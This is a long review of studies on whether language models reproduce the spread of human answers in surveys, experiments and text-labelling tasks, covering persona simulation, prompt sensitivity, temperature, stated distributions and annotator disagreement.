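Few studies can question the same people twice, so most comparisons between models and people rely on polls. A poll records one answer from each of hundreds or thousands of respondents. It cannot separate people who waver from people who firmly disagree, but it measures the spread of answers well. Most polls also record each person's age, sex, education and politics, so researchers can check how much people with the same background differ.

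### The early dispute

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues described thousands of real survey respondents to OpenAI's GPT-3 and had it answer as each of them. They tested for "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that background, attitudes and voting should be related in the model's answers as they are among people. The relationships closely matched the human data in several subgroups. But Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that this standard did not explicitly require the model's answers for people with the same background to vary as much as those people's real answers do.

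In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's simulated survey answers with real ones from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Average opinions were close, but the simulated answers varied much less. Using the simulated data to estimate how opinions depend on background often led to different conclusions from those the real survey supported, and sometimes to opposite ones. The same prompt also produced a different spread of answers at different times.

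Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. If every simulated conservative gave one answer and every simulated liberal gave the other, the link between politics and opinion would have the right direction and the overall average could be right too, but there would be no disagreement within either group.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, without giving the models a persona. The questions covered facts such as sex, health insurance and recent childbirth, and the human data came from about 3.2 million people. The researchers read the probability of each answer letter directly, which avoided sampling noise in the models' answers.

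The entropy of people's answers varies greatly between questions. It is high for a question about sex, because men and women are almost equally numerous, and low for a question about giving birth in the past year, because most people have not. The entropy of a model's answers varied little between questions and depended mainly on the model, because all 43 models had a substantial bias towards the letter A, and some of the smaller ones chose it almost every time.

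The researchers averaged each model's answers over many orders of the options to remove this bias. The models without instruction or preference training then split their answers almost evenly on every question. An even split need not mean a model is undecided. Suppose a model gives 90 per cent probability to whichever of two answers is labelled A. Its answers have an entropy of 0.47 bits in either order, but the average over both orders is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. The extra 0.53 bits is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two orders, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty is prompt brittleness.

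Instruction training moved the models' answers away from an even split, but not reliably towards the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were still nearer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

A model that divides its answers evenly among three options will look closer to a group that splits 40/35/25 than to one that splits 80/15/5, whatever text it learned from. This can mislead anyone who asks whose opinions a model reflects. Santurkar and colleagues found untuned models most similar to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later reported that those were the income, political and religious groups whose answers were closest to an even split in that survey.

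The two critiques seem to conflict, since Bisbee and colleagues found too little variation and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found too much. Their methods probably explain much of the difference. Averaging over orders adds spread, as in the example, and nearly everyone gives the same answer to some census questions, so a model's answers to those can hardly be more uniform than people's. A model without a persona also has no sex or health insurance to report, so it is unclear what its answers should look like.

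### Four models against a lookup table

A simulated respondent should at least predict people's answers better than a simple table of what similar people usually say. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using two surveys. The General Social Survey supplied ten questions about American attitudes, with answers from 14,704 people between 2016 and 2024. The World Values Survey supplied 16 questions, many on ten-point scales, with answers from 91,774 people in 63 countries.

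For each question, the researchers drew about 100 real people and described each one to the models in a short list, which for Americans gave age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. Each model predicted each person's answer twice at temperature 1. The researchers compared the models with a demographic lookup, which returns the most common answer among real people with a similar background, or among a broader group if there are fewer than 20 such people. They built the lookup from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

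They also measured how strongly each model tied answers to groups. The statistic is the between-group share of the variance, $\eta^2$ (eta squared):

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}.$$

$\eta^2$ is 0 if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and 1 if the group determines it. The stereotyping index is the model's $\eta^2$ minus the human $\eta^2$.

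| Single-answer prompt | Exact matches, US attitudes | Exact matches, world values | Median stereotyping index, US | Median stereotyping index, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 38.8% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | 0.05 | 0.14 |

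No language model beat the lookup on either survey. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, beat the lookup on American attitudes using the same background facts, at 62.2 per cent.

Scoring by exact matches, though, penalises the variation that a good simulation of people should have. If similar people split 60/40, always giving the majority answer is right 60 per cent of the time, but a simulation that draws its answers in the human proportions is right only 52 per cent of the time. The penalty is larger on long scales. If 39 per cent of people choose the most common of ten points and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, a simulation that draws its answers in those proportions would match about 19 per cent of them. The scores of 17 to 25 per cent on world values therefore look much worse than they are.

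Chen and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which each model gave a probability for every option and was scored on the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. On American attitudes, Claude Sonnet gave that answer an average probability of 43 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the baseline. On world values, the figures were 15.3 and 15.7 per cent. (These are geometric means, calculated from the published log-losses.) The other models did slightly or considerably worse, so none beat the baseline, but the large deficit on world values mostly disappeared for all but the smallest model.

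The lookup also had an advantage because it came from thousands of real answers to the same question in the same survey, while the models were given none of them. A company that already has such data gains nothing from simulating individuals with these models. A company with a new question has no lookup to use, and the experiment doesn't compare the models with whatever method the company would use instead.

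### Too little variation and too much difference

Some differences between groups were much larger in the models' answers than in people's. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variance in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variance in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the human figure is about 1.5 per cent, and the highest figure for a model was about 67 per cent. The medians in the table show that these are extreme cases.

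At first sight this contradicts the finding that simulated answers vary too little. But one habit can produce both errors. Suppose 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, equally large group agree with a statement. A model that always gives each group's most common answer will have everyone in the first group agree and everyone in the second disagree:

| | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Overall | $\eta^2$ |
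|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 45% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Model | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

The model has removed all the variation within the groups and multiplied the difference between them by ten. Its national total is still exactly right, so a researcher who checked only that total would miss both errors.

The results for American attitudes fit this pattern. The lookup's score suggests that people with similar profiles give the expected answer only about 59 per cent of the time, but two runs of Claude Sonnet on the same profile gave the same answer about 99 per cent of the time. Suchecki and Florès's European survey personas had the same combination of faults.

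Larger models did not do better. Claude Sonnet had a higher median index than the smaller Claude Haiku on both surveys, and Llama 3.3 70B had a higher median index than Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure that ignores the numerical order of the answers, and again found that most models tied answers too closely to groups.

The smaller values of the index deserve some caution, because dividing a sample into groups always produces some difference between them by chance. With no real differences, $\eta^2$ averages $(G-1)/(n-1)$ for $G$ groups and $n$ people. For seven political categories and about 100 people, that is 0.06, as large as several of the medians. Resampling the same people, which is how the researchers calculated their confidence intervals, does not remove this bias. The bias would be largest for countries. If the 90 or so people per question came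 from all 63 countries, most countries would have only one or two of them, and chance alone would produce an $\eta^2$ of about 0.7. The 60 to 69 per cent for gender roles is far too large for this bias to explain.

### Choosing a target group

Exaggerated group differences matter most to someone using the simulation to decide which group to approach. Chen and colleagues imagined a team looking for the group most inclined to a certain view. For each question, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest shares.

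The median gap between groups in Claude Sonnet's answers was 2.3 times the human gap on American attitudes and 2.5 times on world values. Across all four models, the median ratio ranged from 1.3 to 4.7. Sonnet picked the wrong top group in 50 per cent of the comparisons on American attitudes and 72 per cent of those on world values. In 28 per cent of its world values comparisons, Sonnet showed a gap of at least 25 points where the human gap was 10 points or less, and the figure reached 41 per cent for two other models. In one case, people at different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for everyone, while the model's answers differed by 74 points.

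A team acting on that result would target a division that hardly exists. The averages are less certain, again because of the sample size. Suppose that 18 per cent of people in each of seven political groups have a great deal of confidence in banks, and that a perfect simulator draws 28 answers for each group, roughly what 100 people and two runs would provide. The highest and lowest groups would still differ by about 20 points on average, so some of the inflated gaps and wrong choices would occur even with a perfect simulator. When two groups are almost equal, choosing the second-ranked group instead of the first also does the team little harm.

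### Changing the order against running it again

In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested prompt brittleness on the American questions. They first ran the two Claude models twice with an identical prompt to measure how much the answers varied by chance. They then reversed the order of the options and, separately, rewrote the list of background facts as a sentence.

| Answers that changed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
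|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, second run | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Options in reverse order | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| Background as a sentence | about 9% | about 9% |

Reversing the order of the options changed nine times as many of Sonnet's answers as a second run did, and four times as many of Haiku's. On world values, reversal changed 14.3 per cent of Sonnet's answers and 22.6 per cent of Haiku's. On American attitudes, it raised Haiku's share of exact matches from 58.7 to 60.6 per cent, from just below the lookup to just above it, though this rise could be chance.

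Most of the instability in the personas' answers therefore came from a change that should not matter, and a researcher who only ran each persona twice would have missed it.

### Whether temperature restores the spread

If repeated runs agree too often, a higher temperature will make them agree less, but the added variety may not resemble human variety. Raising the temperature cannot change which one-token answer is most likely, but it could improve the match if the model already ranks the answers as people do.

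*Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) tested this with word associations, an old psychological task in which a person sees a word such as "beach" and says the first word that comes to mind. An existing collection contained the replies of about 100 people to each word. The researchers ran three open models 100 times on each of 490 words from this collection, at four temperatures.

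The researchers counted the different first replies to each word and scored how typical the replies were. A score of zero means a reply was as common among people as the average of all the different human replies to that word, and each point above zero means it was one standard deviation more common. People gave 38.4 different replies per word, with an average typicality of 1.67.

| Temperature | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
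|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.9 replies, typicality 1.62 | 1.5 replies, 2.07 | 1.1 replies, 2.60 |
| 1 | 14.5 replies, 1.50 | 6.8 replies, 1.81 | 1.4 replies, 2.56 |
| 1.5 | 24.6 replies, 0.97 | 16.5 replies, 1.41 | 1.8 replies, 2.52 |
| 2 | 33.8 replies, 0.63 | 27.5 replies, 1.00 | 2.6 replies, 2.47 |

At temperature 2, Mistral's replies came close to people's in variety, but many were words that people rarely or never gave. Over all 490 words, it produced 9,749 different replies, compared with 9,175 from people. At temperature 1, its replies were about as typical as people's but less than half as varied. No setting matched people on both measures.

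Temperature hardly affected the replies of Qwen, the largest of the three models. Given "beach", 47 per cent of people said "sand", while Qwen said it in all 100 runs at temperature 1. Its replies were more typical than an average person's, which are sometimes odd. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person, which fits the numbers well. With only three models, though, size is just one possible reason why Qwen differed from the other two.

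The results are slightly more hopeful for numerical decisions. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave 11 models the tasks from nine experiments in operations management, the study of how businesses run things such as inventories and auctions. In a typical experiment, a person plays a manager who must decide how much stock to order before knowing the demand. The human data came from several laboratories that had recently repeated the experiments with people, and the study used as many simulated participants as there had been real ones.

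The models often reproduced the effect that an experiment was designed to find. Qwen2.5 72B, one of the best, did so in seven of the nine experiments. The models matched the spread of people's decisions less well. The researchers measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If people order 40, 50 or 60 units equally often and a model always orders 50, the averages are the same but the distance is 6.7 units.

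Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B's answers with people's. The difference in spread accounted for more than 70 per cent of the distance between them in four experiments, while the difference in averages contributed more in two others. In one stock-ordering task, people's orders covered a wide range, while those of four leading models clustered on a few values.

Some of the missing spread was variation in each person's own decisions. Participants made decisions over many rounds, and people tend to chase recent results, ordering more after a good day and less after a bad one. When Llama wrote out its reasoning, it often gave uncertain conditions as a reason to repeat the same quantity, and in many of the experiments this habit accompanied too little spread. Asking the model to explain its reasoning moved its average decision, sometimes closer to people's, but did little to increase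 the spread. Giving each simulated manager a different background might add variation between managers, but it would not obviously make any of them vary their orders from round to round.

Adjusting the temperature and sampling method narrowed the distance from the human data more consistently than written reasoning did. Sometimes a tuned open model matched or beat proprietary models at their default settings. This does not show that higher temperatures are better, because some runs at high temperatures produced extreme numbers that put the model very far from the human data. Choosing the best setting also requires human answers for comparison, so a researcher who has none for a new task must assume that a setting chosen on another task carries over.

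Tuning may work better for quantities than for words because neighbouring numbers are usually sensible. Randomly changing an order from 9 to 10 gives another believable decision, whereas an unlikely word may be something nobody would say.

Studies of a broader set of simulations also usually find too little variation. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies in which language models played people in markets, games, social networks and other settings. Fourteen compared their results with human data or published findings, and all 14 checked the average. Nine also checked the variance, and seven of those found less variance than among people. Of the other two, one used variance to test the simulation's robustness without comparing it directly with real data, and the other examined how variance changed with the number of simulated people.

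One of the seven used a game in which everyone picks a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. GPT-4's choices peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as people's do, but it chose the numbers in between much less often than people do. The reviewers selected prominent papers, not a random sample, so seven out of nine does not estimate how often simulations fail, but it does make it unlikely that the problem is confined to surveys.

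### Asking for the distribution

A researcher can ask a model what share of people would choose each answer, instead of sampling the model's own answers repeatedly. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on two sets of human data. In the first, 727 Americans rated 144 short moral scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The second was an international survey on family and gender roles in 32 countries, with a target of 1,400 respondents per country and a required minimum of 1,000. The main comparison used 36 of its questions.

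For repeated sampling, each model answered each question 500 times at temperature 1. For stated proportions, the model estimated once, at temperature 0, the share of people who would choose each option. In a third method, the model estimated only the average and standard deviation of people's answers, and the researchers used these to draw a bell curve, cut off at the ends of the scale. A hybrid method averaged the results of the second and third methods.

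The table gives the total variation distance, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, as a percentage. This is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human distribution.

| | Repeated sampling | Stated proportions | Stated average and standard deviation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moral scenarios* | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 47% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 38% | 34% | 31% |
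| GPT-5 | 54% | 27% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3 32B | 63% | 55% | 37% | 39% |
| *Family survey, all countries together* | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 13% | 27% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 24% | 30% | 25% |

Repeated sampling gave the largest distance from the recorded survey answers for every model. The best alternative depended on the model. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 could state proportions directly, while GPT-3.5 did better when asked to estimate only an average and a standard deviation. Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and those proportions were worse than repeated sampling on a measure that accounts for how far apart the options are.

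The moral scenarios are not quite a fair comparison, because the repeated-sampling prompt asked for the model's own rating, while the other prompts asked about a sample of people. A model with a settled moral view should repeat it, so repeated sampling could hardly have reproduced human disagreement. The family survey avoids this problem because its prompt asked the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. Repeated sampling still did just as badly there, and the advantage of stated proportions was larger.

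Llama also answered the family survey in the role of each of 16,000 real participants, given each person's sex, age, country, education, work, religion and type of area. Combining those answers gave a distance of 37 per cent, better than repeated sampling but worse than asking directly for the proportions. For individuals, the correlation between the simulated and actual answers was only 0.28.

Dillion and colleagues cite earlier work, including work from 2025 by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, which also found that stated proportions often came closer to human answers than repeated sampling, personas or token probabilities did. Memory of the published results cannot fully explain the success on the family survey, because the data appeared in August 2025, after both models' training had ended. However, the survey had run four times before, so the models may have learned how people had answered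 similar questions.

If a model predicts on every run that 60 per cent of people would agree, its answers don't vary, even though they describe a great deal of human disagreement. Researchers can check this prediction as they would any other forecast. The success of such forecasts is good evidence that models contain information about how people differ. It also weakens the case for repeated sampling, because the same models' answers did not reflect that information when they gave one person's answer at a time.

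Chen and colleagues found a similar result when they asked for a distribution for each profile instead of a single answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the American population fell from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02. On world values, it fell from as much as 0.38 to less than 0.05 for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. That model's output was unusable 85 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku's was unusable 40 per cent of the time.

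Stated distributions still exaggerated the differences between groups. Claude Sonnet's median stereotyping index on American attitudes was 0.10 with stated distributions and 0.08 with single answers. If the overall spread is nearly right but group membership still explains too much of it, the differences between groups must be too large. The model therefore appears to overestimate how much groups differ, in addition to giving each group that group's most common answer.

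The stated figures are also imprecise. Average moral ratings from random halves of the American participants differed by 0.23 points, which suggests that about 90 people rated each scenario. With so few raters, even a perfect forecast would have had a distance of around 9 per cent, but GPT-5's was 27 per cent. Its estimates of the standard deviation correlated at 0.53 with the real ones, so they indicated only roughly which scenarios divided people most. The correlations for the two older GPT models were 0.32 and 0.35. The estimates also depended on the prompt, and asking for the standard deviation alone worked better than asking for it in a longer list of questions.

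A model's stated confidence is another indirect measure of disagreement among people. All three GPT models reported less confidence in their own moral ratings on scenarios that divided people, with a correlation of −0.44 for GPT-5. But GPT-5's confidence had no clear relation to the size of the error in its average rating, and GPT-4o mini was more confident where its errors were larger.

### When the wording confuses people

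Dillion and colleagues also re-examined the evidence from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, in which changing the meaning of moral scenarios shifted people's ratings much more than models'. Some of the altered scenarios made little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". New participants rated how confusing each scenario was, and the altered ones averaged 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals. People also disagreed more about the altered scenarios, with an average standard deviation of 1.66 instead of 1.30.

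The four models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the altered scenarios than on the originals. Allowing for confusion reduced the difference to 0.63, and allowing for human disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers wrote 72 clearer rewordings that also changed the meaning, and errors on these were only 0.08 points larger, a difference small enough to be chance.

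Confusing wording probably explains much of the earlier failure, but the statistics don't rule out a real one. There were only 30 pairs of scenarios, and the confidence interval for the remaining difference runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes both zero and the original difference. Allowing for human disagreement may also remove too much of the difference. People disagree about scenarios that are hard to judge as well as about badly written ones, and a model that fails on the hard ones has a genuine weakness, as the researchers acknowledge. Neither set of rewordings tests prompt brittleness, because both changed what the scenarios meant.

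Models can help find unclear wording before a survey begins. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings, up from 0.31 for GPT-3.5. GPT-5's estimates of how much people would disagree were much less accurate, so a researcher could rely on it more to flag confusing questions than to predict how divided the public will be on clear ones.

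## Text-labelling studies: do models waver where people disagree?

Even a model whose answers are far too uniform may waver most on the items that people disagree about most. This is a weaker claim than saying that its repeated runs reproduce the proportions of human answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately. The survey comparisons mostly went against the stronger claim. Studies in which several people label each of many texts are a good way to test the weaker one.

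### Disagreement that isn't error

Researchers have asked people to label an exchange in which one person asks "Hey. Everything ok?" and the other replies "I'm just mad at my agent". An annotator could defend classifying the reply as either a yes or a no. The person replying is upset, which suggests no, but "just" suggests that nothing serious is wrong. Plank (2022) uses this example in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* and coins the term *human label variation* for differences between labels that are all plausible, excluding slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. Separating such variation from error is difficult in practice, and Plank notes that researchers have largely neglected the problem.

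In an early test, Pavlovic and Poesio (*The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 to estimate how people had divided over whether texts were offensive, abusive or sexist. It tended to answer 20/80 or 80/20. Those splits have the same entropy, so a model that gave only these two answers would rate every text as equally divisive. But the annotators had agreed unanimously on 42 to 86 per cent of the texts, depending on the collection.

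### Fourteen tasks from political science

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran a larger test with much newer models. They took one yes-or-no labelling task, such as deciding whether a text uses moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published political science studies. For each task, they drew 100 texts at random and wrote a codebook (a set of labelling rules). Three human coders and 13 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then labelled the texts independently.

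They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Among the three coders, alpha ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for spotting emotive rhetoric. The researchers measured the models' disagreement about a text using Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. This is roughly the chance that two models picked at random disagree, and it cannot exceed 0.5.

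| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the coders (all models except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Disagreement among models where the coders were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models where the coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed roughly three times as much on texts that split the coders as on texts that didn't, which is good evidence for a version of the weaker claim. On the split texts, the average model matched the majority label about two thirds of the time. A coder picked at random from the three would have matched it just as often, because every split was two to one.

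In the tasks with higher agreement, two coders gave different labels to about 13 per cent of texts on average, and two models to about 12 per cent. In the other tasks, the figures were about 25 per cent for coders and 15 per cent for models. So the models disagreed much less than the coders in the tasks people found harder, although both disagreed on many of the same texts.

The paper's three authors did the coding themselves and knew what they hoped to find. They were doctoral students in political science, but they did not practise the tasks or discuss difficult cases, because the models could not either. A trained team would probably have agreed more often and been harder for the models to match.

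Nakamura and colleagues ran two checks with outsiders. Five subject specialists labelled texts from two of the tasks. For each task, they labelled ten texts on which the models disagreed least and ten on which they disagreed most. Pairs of specialists gave the same label 93 per cent of the time on the first group and 60 per cent on the second, not far above the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. The pattern therefore does not depend on the researchers' judgement, though the sample was small.

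The other check was a preregistered study of 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one task. Disagreement among them rose from 0.24 on the texts that divided the models least to 0.38 on those that divided them most. The workers matched the authors less well than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.33. (Both figures are low partly because half of the texts were chosen for being contentious.)

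### One model, many prompts

The 13 models could disagree with one another even if each gave the same answer every time. To see whether individual models waver, Nakamura and colleagues tested seven open models separately. They built 64 versions of each prompt by including or leaving out six components, such as the definition of the topic and the classification rules. In another test, they ran the same prompt ten times at temperature 1 and recorded whether the label ever changed.

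| | Disagreement across 64 prompts, coders unanimous | Same, coders split | Label changed in ten runs, coders unanimous | Same, coders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 2% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 1% | 2% |
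| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 12% | 15% |

The prompt figures are for the seven tasks with higher human agreement, but results were similar for the other seven. Six of the seven models were more sensitive to the prompt on texts the coders disagreed about. The exception, Mistral 7B, was the most sensitive model on texts the coders agreed about, and was slightly less sensitive on those they disagreed about.

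Repeated runs were a poorer signal of disagreement among the coders. Only the first three models in the table changed their labels significantly more often on texts that the coders disagreed about. The Gemma models and Qwen2.5 7B hardly ever changed a label, so ten runs could reveal little about them, while Mistral changed its labels nearly as often when the coders agreed as when they didn't. A researcher with one model would usually learn more about which texts are contested by varying the prompt than by repeating the same one.

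However, this isn't a clean test of prompt brittleness, because some of the prompts left out information. Leaving out the classification rules should matter most for texts near the boundary between two labels.

### Clearer rules

If unclear rules cause disagreement, clarifying them should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a task that separates political from military content in foreign-policy records. Their revised codebook had sharper definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the coders, measured by alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the new codebook, perhaps because it was more complex.

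The coders had an advantage, since they had written the new rules and had already labelled the same texts. The researchers also tested crowd workers who had done neither, randomly assigning 10 to the old codebook and 12 to the new one. Disagreement was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new. This is the best evidence in the study that ambiguity causes disagreement, because the researchers changed the rules and kept the texts the same, but it comes from only one task and 22 people.

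General features of the texts, such as rare words and negation, did not predict which ones would be contested. The coders disagreed more on longer texts, but none of the six features clearly predicted disagreement among the models. This may be because such features don't capture how the codebook applies to a passage. In one contested passage, a British minister praises a colleague's campaigning and promises to be "delighted to meet her". Whether that counts as emotive rhetoric or ordinary parliamentary courtesy depends on the codebook.

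More information does not always reduce disagreement. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five people judged whether a statement followed from a photo's caption, contradicted it or did neither, and then judged the same statement against the photo itself. Across 225 such pairs, disagreement fell for 63 and rose for 85. A photo can settle a question that the caption leaves open, but it also gives people more to interpret. The revised codebook, by contrast, told people which interpretation to use.

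### Questions that divide survey respondents

A codebook at least aims at one correct label, whereas a question of opinion has none. Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared eight measures of a model's uncertainty with the answers to 38 questions from the Pew Research Center, each of which at least 5,000 people had answered. The models were Llama and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. Three measures reached a correlation of at least 0.3 for most of them:

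- the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens;
- the probability of each answer;
- how much that probability varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network.

Only the entropy measure tests whether models waver on divisive questions. The other two measures compare each answer option with the share of people who chose it, which is closer to the stronger claim. The entropy measure matched people better in smaller models, while the other two matched people better in larger ones.

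A combination of the five measures that apply to whole questions depended less on size. It correlated with human disagreement at about 0.5 on questions held back for testing and at more than 0.6 on the full set. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because five useless measures fitted to 38 questions would typically reach a correlation of nearly 0.4. With so few questions, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

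The follow-up, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025), tested ten models on 2,998 poll questions. For every model, most of the entropy measures correlated at 0.5 or more with human disagreement, with no clear effect of model size. Yet the models picked people's favourite answer only 27 to 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 27 per cent for guessing, and their rankings of the options matched people's hardly better than chance. On the face of it, these results strongly support the weaker claim but count against the stronger one.

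But the questions had different numbers of options, and entropy can be higher when there are more of them. For example, a survey might have two questions with two options each, where people split 50/50 on one and 90/10 on the other, and two questions with five options each, where people split evenly on one and 60/10/10/10/10 on the other. A model that gives every option the same probability has no information about what divides people, but its entropy would still have a correlation of 0.92 with theirs. The paper describes no adjustment for this, so the number of options could account for much of its result. Dividing each entropy by the maximum possible for that question would be a simple check.

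The follow-up also tested calibration, or whether a model is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. It used the exam questions in MMLU, which all have four options, so the same problem does not arise. For nearly all the models and subjects, higher entropy over the answer letters went with more mistakes, though the link was only mild to moderate. Ni and colleagues point out that calibration is a different ability from detecting disagreement. If 60 per cent of people choose A and the researcher counts A as correct, a model that is always certain of A is perfectly calibrated, but its answers do not show that 40 per cent of people disagreed.

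### Emotion labels

In a labelling study, the options are usually the same for every text, which avoids the problem with the poll questions. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four models assign one of 28 categories to each of 2,000 Reddit comments. Each model labelled each comment 40 times, at temperatures from 0 to 1. The rank correlation between the entropy of a model's labels and the entropy of people's labels was only 0.20 to 0.24.

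Each comment had only three to five annotators, so the human entropies are imprecise, which lowers any correlation with them. But RoBERTa, a much smaller model that other developers had trained on people's labels from the same collection, reached a correlation of 0.47 despite this imprecision, although it may have seen some of these comments in training. The sample also contained extra comments on which everyone or no one agreed, which should have made the pattern easier to detect. The weaker claim therefore barely holds here.

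The link between model uncertainty and human disagreement also varies among newer models. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that in one collection of texts, people agreed more where Sonnet 5 concentrated its probability on a single label. The relationship was weaker and less regular for Qwen3-32B.

### Does reasoning help?

Many recent models learn to reason through training that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Because these problems have one right answer, the training could plausibly make a model worse at recognising that people disagree. Ni and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, comparing each with a conventional model built on the same base. The models estimated what share of annotators would give a text a positive label, in tasks on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies.

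On texts where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, the reasoning models gave the better estimate in only 9 of 50 comparisons. But the differences were modest. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average error was about 25 percentage points for the reasoning models, 26 for conventional models that answered directly, and 21 for conventional models told to reason step by step. Writing out reasoning therefore isn't harmful in itself. None of the three groups estimated the level of disagreement well, since always answering "50 per cent" would have given an error of at most 17 points on these texts.

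Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the reasoning model and the conventional model gave different estimates. In 85 per cent of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the conventional model considered people's different backgrounds.

The weaker claim needs a different test: whether a model's estimates are closer to an even split on texts that divide people more. On randomly chosen texts, the reasoning models did better at this in 40 per cent of comparisons, which is not significantly different from half. So there is evidence that this kind of training makes models worse at estimating the split on contested texts, but no clear evidence that it makes them worse at finding those texts. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so the experiment needs repeating on newer models.

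In 95 per cent of comparisons, asking a model what share of annotators would choose a label identified contested texts better than sampling ten answers from it. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label. The advantage of stated proportions in the survey experiments therefore extends to finding contested texts.

### Ambiguity as a common cause

Readers can disagree about a text even when none of them wavers, as when one always counts parliamentary courtesies as emotive rhetoric and another never does. An ambiguous text can both divide readers in this way and lead a model to give two labels nearly equal probabilities. A correlation between human disagreement and model uncertainty therefore doesn't show that the model's uncertainty resembles any person's.

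People's reported confidence suggests that such firm readings are common. Riedler and colleagues asked their annotators how sure they were on a scale from 1 to 6. For statements about captions, confidence averaged 5.39 when all five people agreed and a somewhat lower but still fairly high 4.67 when they split three to two. The researchers also tested 13 models that can process images, and the models' uncertainty only weakly tracked people's. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison assumes a group's disagreement can stand in for uncertainty, and that the result may not carry over to individuals.

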